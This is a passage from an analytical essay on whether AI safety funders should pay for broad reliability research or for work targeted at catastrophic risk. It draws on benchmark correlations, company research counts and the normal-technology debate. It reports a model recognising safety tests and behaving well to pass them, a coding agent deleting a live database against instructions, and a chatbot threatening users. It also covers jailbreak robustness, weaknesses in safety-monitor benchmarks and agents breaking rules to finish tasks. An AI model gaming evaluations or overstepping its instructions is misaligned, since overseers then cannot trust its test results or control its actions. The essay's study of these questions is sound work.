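| Adversarial robustness, language | ANLI 81.5%; AdvGLUE 65.5%; AdvGLUE++ 45.8%; three jailbreak tests −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Adversarial robustness, images | ImageNet-A 97.9%; gradient-based attack −41.8% |
| Withholding weapons-related knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as a low correlation. By comparison, they noted that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and that their own capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in multi-turn conversations, correlates with the capabilities score at well above 67.5%. Comparing those two figures slightly overstates how closely MT-Bench tracks capabilities, because a test usually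 correlates better with a combined score than with another single test. If the capabilities score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability test should correlate with it at about 84%, which is slightly above MT-Bench's correlation.

The 40% cutoff is a reasonable judgement. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce correlations of up to about 39% in either direction 95% of the time, and the uncertainty is larger here because many of the models come from the same families. The gap between Discrim-Eval at 33.2% and AdvGLUE++ at 45.8% is therefore too small to mean much, but the gap between 20% and 95% for calibration is large enough to be meaningful.

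A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so more capable models do well on it even if they are no better calibrated. Root-mean-square calibration error leaves out the second term. A grant-maker who saw only the word "calibration" in a proposal could not tell which of the two measures the applicant meant to improve.

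Results for robustness are similarly mixed. More capable models did better on older tests, which use typos, reworded sentences or unusual photographs. They did no better against jailbreaks, and if anything a little worse. The large negative numbers for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge mean that these problems got worse as models improved, rather than being reduced as a by-product.

### Newer models and agents

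*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication of the earlier study. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks, dropping four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, as it was for dangerous knowledge in the earlier study. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues averaged correlations between pairs of benchmarks instead of building a single capabilities score, so their results support the general pattern but do not confirm any particular percentage.

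They also found that, in a subset of benchmarks, having a language model grade free-text answers predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. This could affect the 2024 results, since ETHICS, TruthfulQA and most of the capability tests have fixed correct answers, whereas the jailbreak tests require someone or something to judge free text. The format may explain part of the contrast between the two groups, but not all of it, because MT-Bench also uses free text and still tracks capability closely.

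The evidence is less settled for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to read a record of what an agent did and say whether it was unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a 76% correlation with their scores on a general knowledge test under the headline metric, but only 16% when the researchers counted just the harmless records that each model correctly passed. That lower figure had been 85% on the first nine models. They also found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks on seven models, but it vanished on 18. A quarter of random seven-model samples gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. A capability correlation from a handful of models, such as the four invented ones above, is therefore very little evidence.

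*PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would choose dangerous actions in agent-like scenarios. The correlation between a model's safety on this test and its Chatbot Arena rating was only about 0.10, which is evidence against the view that better products will automatically make safer choices.

### What a correlation can't tell a funder

Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should not work on safety properties that rise with capability, because those will probably improve in later models. This is a sensible first filter, and it matches Open Philanthropy's reason for turning down studies of hallucinations, but it doesn't show whether the research would be done without the money.

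Suppose a grant pays for a public training dataset, every developer uses it, and each hypothetical model's honesty score rises by ten points. The correlation with capability is still 80%, although the grant produced the whole improvement. The correlation only compares models with each other at one moment, so it can't establish additionality, which depends on what they would all have scored without the grant.

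Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer, is a real case of this. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. It turned out to make chatbots much more useful, and developers adopted it widely. MT-Bench measures roughly what RLHF trains for, so its high correlation with capability may partly result from that adoption. Ren and colleagues allow for this, saying that researchers can move on if a widely used technique ties robustness to capability. But then a high correlation can mean either that an area never needed funding or that earlier funding succeeded, and a funder deciding what to pay for next would want to know which.

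It also matters that most grants pay for methods. If a team tests a method on one fixed model and finds fewer failures, the improvement can't have come from a bigger model. Even the Brier score may be a fair measure here. Ren and colleagues reply that norms of controlling for capability rarely last. They point to research on corrupted images, which at first used metrics that controlled for capability and later drifted away from them. But a funder can write such controls into a grant, and NSF's rule against gains from ordinary performance was a step in that direction.

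A benchmark score may also rise too slowly. The score could track capability almost perfectly while the best model still fails one time in a hundred, which is fine for a shopping assistant but not for a surgical robot.

Low correlations are also easy to over-read, because they don't show that companies will neglect a problem or that the problem matters for catastrophic risk. Bigger models may not resist jailbreaks any better, but a developer embarrassed by jailbreaks in the press has good reason to pay people to fix them. CrowS-Pairs, which tests for social stereotypes, easily passes the 40% test, but few people think stereotypes could cause a disaster on the scale that frontier-risk funders have in mind. Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses their data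 and shows that, apart from the three jailbreak tests, benchmarks with low capability correlations mostly don't correlate with each other, so removing capability doesn't leave a single quantity called safety.

The evidence for the by-product argument is weakest for the areas that received most of the NSF programme's money. Half of the programme's known projects concern vehicles and robots, but Ren and colleagues tested chat models and image classifiers. They also left out transparency and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks.

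### What companies have reason to do

Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, checked part of the claim that companies neglect basic or slow research. They took 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them by topic. Companies keep some research private, so the researchers also asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

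Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, for 24%. Robustness came third with 13%, or ten papers. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had all three reasons to pursue it. Unpredictable behaviour is embarrassing, as Microsoft found when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Regulators may demand proof of robustness for driverless cars and surgical robots, and a company can't sell in those markets without it. The researchers also suspected that companies hold back much of their robustness research to avoid helping attackers, which would make the topic less neglected than ten papers suggest.

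This supports the critics, at least for robustness that customers would notice. Yet frontier-risk funders also pay for robustness, sometimes deliberately. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others had committed funding to it during 2025. It plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, working on subjects that include robustness and deception. Its earlier work showed that even AI systems with superhuman skill can have critical vulnerabilities. A company has less reason to publicise such flaws in its own product, so an outside group may add something even in a busy field.

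Delaney and colleagues picked out three topics with few or no papers and little prospect that companies would take them up:

- *Model organisms of misalignment* (one paper) are simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive, for example, to see whether safety methods work on them. Companies may fear alarming headlines, new regulation, and liability for dangers they have demonstrated themselves.
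- *Multi-agent safety* (no papers) concerns failures that arise when AI systems interact. It is hard to say whose fault such a failure is, so no one company has much reason to prevent it.
- *Safety by design* (two papers) looks for alternatives to current training methods, including systems that come with formal proofs. It could take years, and the first results might be less capable than ordinary models.

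Two of these are clearly targeted topics, which again supports the critics, because the work that companies neglect most is often work that a frontier-risk funder would choose anyway. Safety by design is less clear-cut. NSF asked for end-to-end guarantees, and many of its investigators came from formal methods. If companies avoid that kind of research because it is slow, some of NSF's robotics grants may have had higher additionality than their titles suggest, though a guarantee for a robot might not help with a much stronger system. A topic that companies ignore may also already have substantial funding from elsewhere. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, put £59 million into AI with formal safety guarantees.

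The counts stop in July 2024 and cover only three companies, so they are a poor guide to those companies' current work. Strauss and colleagues covered more companies and eight more months, and included research on AI products already in use. They found a different gap, in research on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright or factual errors, which made up only 4% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities published 53 papers on medicine and 53 on misinformation, while the companies published nine and eight.

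The exception is accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors. The companies published 24 papers on it and the universities 28, although the universities produced more than twice as many generative-AI papers overall. Customers notice wrong answers and may leave. A company has less reason to publish on harm that affects non-customers or could lead to a lawsuit, and perhaps some reason not to look for it. These counts rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, so they miss papers with unusual wording, but those omissions probably don't explain a six-to-one gap on medicine.

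The additionality of reliability research therefore varies by project. A grant to reduce a chatbot's factual errors probably adds little. A grant to study how the same chatbot misleads hospital patients may add a lot, but the benefit is mostly to patients and only weakly connected to catastrophe. Targeted grants vary too. A grant to improve RLHF funds work in the largest category of company research, and could easily add less than the hospital study. The waste argument is strongest as a comparison between work on visible product faults and work on neglected subjects such as multi-agent safety, and much weaker as a general claim about broad and targeted grants.

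Some duplication is also worth paying for, because company money can't buy fully independent tests. Companies have good reason to test their own models for dangerous abilities, but Delaney and colleagues point out that they also have reason to make the tests easy to pass. Paying an outside firm only partly solves this, since a firm that designs easy tests may get more business. They suggest that governments and philanthropists fund evaluations however much the companies spend.

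### Faster progress and false reassurance

A broad grant could speed up the development of dangerous systems, which would be worse than wasting the money. RLHF is the usual example. Delaney and colleagues add that interpretability may help engineers design better models, and that testers may learn how to build better agents when they equip a model to browse the internet to test its capabilities. Ren and colleagues use the phrase "safety via capabilities" for work that raises some safety scores without reducing overall risk. In their results, the same growth in capability that improved truthfulness scores also gave models more knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons.

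Critics can't argue with equal force that the same grant is wasted and that it speeds companies up. If companies would have done the research anyway, the grant hardly speeds them up, and if they would not have found the result for years, the grant wasn't redundant. Both objections can hold for a portfolio in which most grants change nothing and one produces something like RLHF. A funder might reasonably fear that one grant more than it regrets the others. But targeted grants carry the same risk, since RLHF began as alignment research.

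False reassurance needs much less money to do damage. A small grant can pay for a benchmark that dozens of companies later cite. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that a program which answered "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, would score 0.690 on the headline metric. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The metric, called $F_1$, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always warns catches all of them and is right $\pi$ of the time, which gives

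$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.690$$

OpenAI's o3-mini was the best model at recognising harmless records but scored only 0.702. A developer choosing a monitor from the headline scores alone could easily pick a worse one.

Results on BBQ, a bias benchmark, have already misled people outside the laboratory. BBQ asks questions about social situations. In its unambiguous version, the text contains the answer, so the questions test reading comprehension more than fairness. Its creators included that version for comparison with the ambiguous questions, but Ren and colleagues complained that Google DeepMind and other developers reported it as a safety result. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy still correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and that BBQ was often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial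 releases.

Grant applicants face a similar temptation to describe capability work as safety work when a funder wants safety. Ren and colleagues list "optimizing grant applications" among the causes of safetywashing. Before paying for a new benchmark, a funder could ask for three cheap checks: its correlation with capability across a couple of dozen models, that correlation under a second metric, and the score of a program that always gives the same answer.

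## What is broad reliability research worth if catastrophe is unlikely?

In the waste argument, a reliability grant is worth only what it adds to preventing catastrophe. Many researchers would start with the harm AI systems already do. Epic, a health-software company, supplied hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In practice it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing its predictions partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

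Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton describe this failure in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A method for catching such errors early would have helped patients whether or not AI ever causes a catastrophe. One rough way to value such research is by how much sooner it brings a fix. Suppose a faulty alert tool causes 20 avoidable deaths a year, a $500,000 project has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the fault, and hospitals would otherwise have found it two years later. The project then saves four lives on average, at $125,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American medicine but expensive compared with the best global health charities. The numbers are invented, but the estimate doesn't depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

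Even this simple calculation needs an estimate of how much harm a fault does, and for most AI systems nobody has a good one. Ordinary AI harms certainly exist, but their total is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures, relies on news reports and so reflects what journalists choose to cover.

### Why AI might be a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building products, which is slower, and getting organisations to use them, which is slower still. Electric power did little for factory productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. On this view, most benefits and risks come from deployment, so a sudden advance in a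 laboratory matters less than it seems to.

They think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still run on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years because each round of real-world testing had to stay small enough to be safe. Use is limited even in ordinary office work. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. That survey predates the current generation of AI agents.

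Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal in this sense, entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than a machine takeover. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question.

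The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, rejects most of this. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes six of the essay's theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that funders and governments can give speculative risks lower priority. I think the asteroid comparison supports the critics on that last point.

 2% was a reason for astronomers to keep measuring, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policy to make reducing uncertainty a priority.

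### What the normal-technology view would fund

*AI as Normal Technology* proposes to address catastrophic risk through resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. It sorts resilience policies into four groups and describes three of them as "no regret", meaning they help however AI turns out. The no-regret policies include more funding for research on AI risks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the original paper should have been clearer about the value of resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

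The research they have in mind differs from most of the NSF awards. They want studies of how criminals actually use AI, which they say is badly under-studied. They also want better ways for people to control AI systems, such as automatic shut-offs, actions users can reverse, and simple, dependable systems that supervise more capable ones. Against phishing, they would put more effort into email filters and browser security than into training models to refuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

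*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The paper calls for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of orders for synthetic biology. It argues that the US government has neglected such work because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict AI companies by itself. A philanthropist might therefore achieve a lot here. But a frontier-risk funder worried about engineered pandemics would want to pay for the screening anyway, so this is only partly an argument for broad grants.

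Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the market to make AI products dependable, with regulation filling the gaps. Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving companies they compare, has the best safety record, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They expect badly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense. This supports the critics, since it suggests that companies will pay for much reliability work themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample. It is easy to tell whose car crashed but very hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone, so companies have had less reason to fix their algorithms. Broad grants look most valuable for harms that are hard to prove, which fits Strauss and colleagues' finding that companies publish few papers on medicine and misinformation.

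In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three authors of *AI 2027*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*'s newsletter. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved and that research on it deserves investment. They gave four examples:

- chain-of-thought monitorability, or whether people can keep catching bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning;
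- mechanistic interpretability;
- scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that know or can do more than their supervisors;
- the science of generalisation, or how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.

They also agreed on developing controls that would work even if alignment fails, on independent audits, and on metrics to show which of the two futures is arriving. They still disagree about how much alignment matters. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as one helpful tool among several, while *AI 2027* predicts that the other tools will fail against systems far more capable than people.

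The four examples of common ground between these camps closely resemble a targeted funder's call for proposals, rather than general reliability research. Only generalisation overlaps much with ordinary robustness, since an X-ray model that fails at a second hospital has generalised badly. Five people's examples are hardly a complete agenda, and Narayanan and Kapoor would surely add research on social harms to a list of their own. Still, these two are among the best-known sceptics of frontier-risk funders, and they back some work that those funders already support.

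### Is reliability research already AI safety?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to defining AI safety by existential risk. They argue that this definition may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, could mislead the public into thinking the field is only about extinction, and may create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions.

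To show how broad the field already is, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. They then removed papers that had no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow domain, leaving 383.

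Of the eight kinds of risk identified, noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images, had the most papers. Lack of monitoring, which covers both interpretability and breaches of privacy, came second. Undesirable behaviour had the fewest, including the few papers directly about existential risk.

The search terms probably influenced this ranking. "Robust" is the standard word for methods that work despite noise, so searching for it finds many of them, though the requirement for a safety motivation should have removed some. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, where much frontier-risk research first appears. Their coverage ended before most of the growth in frontier-safety papers at the main conferences. Their review is therefore good evidence that a large literature on ordinary failures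 existed by 2023, but weak evidence about its share of all safety research, then or now.

It also doesn't test the three objections, which concern how people react to a definition and may well be right. But a funder could accept all three, use "AI safety" in the broad sense, and still reserve one budget for catastrophic risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that interest from more people could bring in more funding. Everyone might gain if it did, but if funding stayed the same, a wider definition would spread it over more work, as critics of drift fear.

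In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety projects as those that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They argue that the usual division between catastrophic and lesser harms hides common causes. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. They also object to gatekeeping based on how researchers describe their work. Two teams could run similar experiments on a present-day model, and only the team that already believes in catastrophic risk would think to describe its results as relevant to future systems. They therefore want safety funders to consider work that applicants don't present as reducing catastrophic risk.

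A targeted funder can accept that last request almost entirely. Judging a proposal by what it would achieve rather than its wording is also the best protection against applicants who copy phrases from the call for proposals. But the funder can consider work that doesn't mention catastrophe without funding work that has no bearing on it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and want all efforts to reduce AI harm to compete on their merits. They accept that catastrophic risk would lose its automatic priority, but say it would still come first if work on it reduced more harm, which they doubt. Yet comparing the merits of a hospital study and a control evaluation requires a view of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, which is what the two sides disagree about. If funders judge work by how much harm it reduces, they also have no reason to consider only AI, so reliability research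 has to compete with vaccines and road safety too.

### Whose money is it?

Critics of the case for direct value argue that a fund raised to prevent AI catastrophes shouldn't pay for fraud detection, just as it shouldn't buy malaria nets, even though nets are an excellent cause. The strength of this objection depends on who gave the money and what they were told.

Donors spending their own money may support any causes they choose. Coefficient Giving's donors already support global health as well as AI safety, and they would wrong nobody by also funding robots that help older people at home. If they came to think catastrophe unlikely, they could openly start a budget for reliability research and compare it with their other causes. But if they still consider catastrophe the main danger and count the robots as spending to prevent it, they get less of what they wanted. They also mislead other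 donors, who may look at the total for frontier risk and conclude that the field needs less help than it does.

The reply is stronger against a fund that pools money from many donors. Donors to EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund choose it for its stated focus. A manager who spent their gifts on a study of welfare algorithms, only because unfair welfare decisions are bad, would override that choice.

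The reply mostly fails against a general science agency. NSF's own budget comes from taxpayers with many different worries, and nobody raised it to prevent an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that people with a wide range of values can accept, and that remain useful even if the assumptions behind them prove false. Reliability research easily meets both conditions. Unreliability was also the most frequently mentioned concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people. But the same principle requires an agency to give some weight to citizens who fear a catastrophe, particularly if few others will fund research on preventing one. A public body can also take on a narrower duty, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it accepted money from companies and philanthropies for alignment.

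The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme combined mainstream research money from NSF with frontier-risk money from Open Philanthropy. NSF could justify an award for safer self-driving cars by pointing to fewer crashes, but Open Philanthropy could justify its share that way only if reducing crashes was one of its goals.

### Do unreliable agents blur the line?

Some recent grants are harder to classify as either broad reliability research or frontier-risk work. In December 2025 the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* announced $412,500 over two years to make systems of several AI agents safer and more reliable. The researchers will collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and use them to train the system that coordinates the agents. The university's main example makes the grant sound broad: an insurance company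 wants to automate underwriting and claims but fears hallucinations and privacy breaches. But the team is especially interested in unsafe behaviour that nobody has specified in advance, which a frontier-risk funder would also want to prevent, and Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety.

The people on each side overlap as well. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records a grant of $863,143 for a project led by Narayanan to measure how well AI can do AI research, an ability central to the *AI 2027* scenario. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences also helped fund a study he co-wrote with Kapoor on ordinary agent failures, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

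Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. One of their 12 measures is outcome consistency. If an agent completes a task in a share $p$ of its runs, its score on that task works out as

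$$1 - 4p(1-p)$$

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 on that task, and so does one that fails in all five, since a user can at least plan around it. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give only 0.04.

Consistency was low in every model. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones, even as the models became much more accurate. Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to resolve over time, but this evidence suggests they are resolving only in part. Newer models judged their own chances more realistically and broke fewer rules, but they were little better at giving the same result twice. Two sets of tasks, one of them very small, can't settle the matter for agents in general, but they suggest that work on consistency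 would add more than work on accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add in *New Paper*, a summary of the study, that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability.

The *AI 2027* team and their sceptics agreed in a joint statement that agents might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. The team thought such flaws would probably be fixed within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. The longer such flaws would otherwise last, the more direct value there is in research that fixes them sooner.

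Failures by AI agents can already resemble the start of a frontier-risk scenario. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several incidents from 2026, including a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If an AI system carries out that kind of unauthorised access on its own, it comes close to one of the routes to catastrophe listed in California's law. However, the law counts an incident as catastrophic only above a set level of deaths, injuries or damage.

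An agent that breaks a rule by accident can look like one that breaks it to finish its task. Investigators could tell them apart by rerunning the task many times, as Rabanser and colleagues did. An agent that broke the rule now and then for no apparent reason would be unreliable in the ordinary sense, while one that broke it whenever obeying would stop it from finishing would be closer to the competent violations Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to study. The same tests and records would be useful to both kinds of funder.

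The remedies can still differ. Rabanser and colleagues excluded alignment and deliberate attacks from their study, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Making that agent more consistent would only make it pursue those goals more dependably.

Both kinds of funder also need to know about failures, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that incidents may go unreported even under the EU's rules. Research on incident reporting would count as broad by most definitions. It would help measure the total harm from ordinary failures, which nobody can do now, and it might give early warning of worse ones.

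## Does reliability research reduce risks from the most advanced systems?

Most of the disagreement about transfer is over whether methods that make present systems reliable also reduce catastrophic risk from much stronger ones (the continuity assumption).

Reliability research reduces risks from the most advanced systems only if present and future failures have causes in common and the methods keep working as systems improve, even on a system capable of getting around them. An X-ray model that fails at a second hospital and an advanced agent that misbehaves in deployment could both be facing conditions unlike those in their training. But the agent, unlike the X-ray model, might be able to tell when someone is testing it and change its behavior.

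*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic partly suppressed the internal signal associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. The continuity assumption, that methods which work on weaker models will also work on stronger ones, therefore failed for the tests, even though the model was not superintelligent. It held for the repair, which used a technique that researchers had first tried on much weaker models.

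### Easy problems and decisive ones

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most of his field works on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he describes two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets modest results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob in this way even if everyone acts in good faith.

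Wentworth adds that people avoid the hardest problems even before funders get involved. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that a system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Engineers ordinarily rely on seeing faults to fix them, and tampering could hide those faults. Carol can't see where to start, so she returns to an easier problem and finds a reason to think that working on it will help.

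Wentworth describes how a field could go wrong but does not try to prove that it has. He assumes that the popular problems are mostly not the decisive ones and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also grants that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones. He mainly criticizes people who already work on AI safety, many of whom are natural recipients of targeted grants. If he is right, targeted grants achieve less than their funders believe. That could even make transfer higher than critics of drift suppose, though Wentworth would presumably think little of either kind of grant.

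Some readers accused Wentworth of comparing real research with an ideal that nobody has achieved. Progress on a hard problem may not look like progress at the time. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that didn't address the true problem of meaning, but those networks later overtook the researchers' own methods. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which work the field rewards, and that he wanted research that would still be relevant once somebody had solved the rest of the problem. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he thought might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

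Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, has a milder objection. He argues that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worries that companies will use alignment techniques to make extremely cautious, inoffensive chatbots, and that people annoyed by them might turn against alignment itself. He does not oppose work on present systems, which he thinks can motivate and ground research on worse failures. His distinction still matters when judging grants, because a funder who rewards a team for how rarely its chatbot offends anyone will get different research from one who rewards it for finding out whether the chatbot has hidden goals.

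Stephen Casper of MIT shares Christiano's worry about a backlash but rejects the idea that the two kinds of work are disjoint. In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, he argues that safe self-driving cars would require better robustness, reliability and anomaly detection, and that good recommendation systems would require better ways to tell what people truly want from what they seem to want. He finds it very hard to imagine success on such problems without tools that people could adapt for higher stakes. The recommendation example is more persuasive, since a system that learns the wrong goal from people's behaviour is already a small alignment failure. But Casper relies on what he can imagine and doesn't trace any tool from a near-term use to a higher-stakes one.

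In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that safety approaches that show no sign of working on current models will succeed on future ones. His doubt is reasonable, and it counts against some of the theoretical work that Wentworth would like to see. But an approach that works on current models may still fail on future ones. Anthropic's tests, for example, appeared to work until a model learned to recognise them.

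Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doesn't think any current line of research, including his own, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. But he says that adding value for the systems that come before it "would be enough to justify investment" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). On this view, research on current models might carry over to several later generations and then stop working. How much those generations matter depends on which catastrophe a funder wants to prevent. The harms listed in California's law, such as expert help with a biological weapon, don't require superintelligence.

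### Putting a number on continuity

In 2020, people who called AI safety neglected were typically counting a hundred or so researchers who worked on it by name. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, thought they had left out academics who did relevant work for other reasons. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020), he estimated the relevant share of academic AI research, $SR$, as

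$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

The symbols are all shares:

- $C$ is the share of AI research that aims at new capabilities;
- $S$ is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems;
- $CS$ is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety;
- $SL$ is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning control of extremely advanced systems.

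The left-hand product covers capabilities research that happens to be useful for safety. Leech's standard example is work on robustness, because a system that breaks on noisy input is both unsafe and less capable. The right-hand product covers research that aims at safety from the start.

Suppose that $C$ is 0.8, $S$ is 0.05, and both $CS$ and $SL$ are 0.1. These numbers are invented. Then

$$SR = (0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) + (0.05 \times 0.1) = 0.008 + 0.005 = 0.013$$

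Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. If there were 90,000, 1.3% of them would be 1,170 people. He then applied an 80% discount, counting each of them as a fifth of someone who works explicitly on advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 234 people. A 2019 review of safety research covered about 110 AI researchers, so in this example academics contribute about twice as much as the whole explicit field.

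$SL$ expresses the continuity assumption as a number. It appears in both products, so halving it halves the answer, and setting it to zero removes the academic contribution. Leech acknowledged that mainstream work would have almost no relevance if short-term and long-term safety were two separate classes of problem, and he had little confidence in his particular estimates.

Even if Leech is right about the total, broad grants may still be a poor buy. In the example, a short-term safety project picked at random has a one-in-ten chance of being relevant, and relevant work counts for a fifth as much as targeted work. If all researchers cost the same, transfer is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, so it takes fifty dollars of broad research to match one targeted dollar. Academia contributes a lot in this model because it is so large. A funder who could pick out the relevant tenth in advance by reading proposals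 carefully would raise transfer tenfold, to 0.2. Leech's conclusion also slightly weakens the case for broad grants, because if academics already do this much useful work for their own reasons, paying them to do it adds less.

Buck Shlegeris, who now leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the discount should be bigger. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. He guessed that explicit safety research accounted for about 70% of all the valuable work. On that guess, the 1,170 academics in the example would produce three sevenths as much as the 110 explicit researchers, or as much as 47 of those researchers. Each academic would then count for 0.04 of an explicit researcher, a discount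 of 96%.

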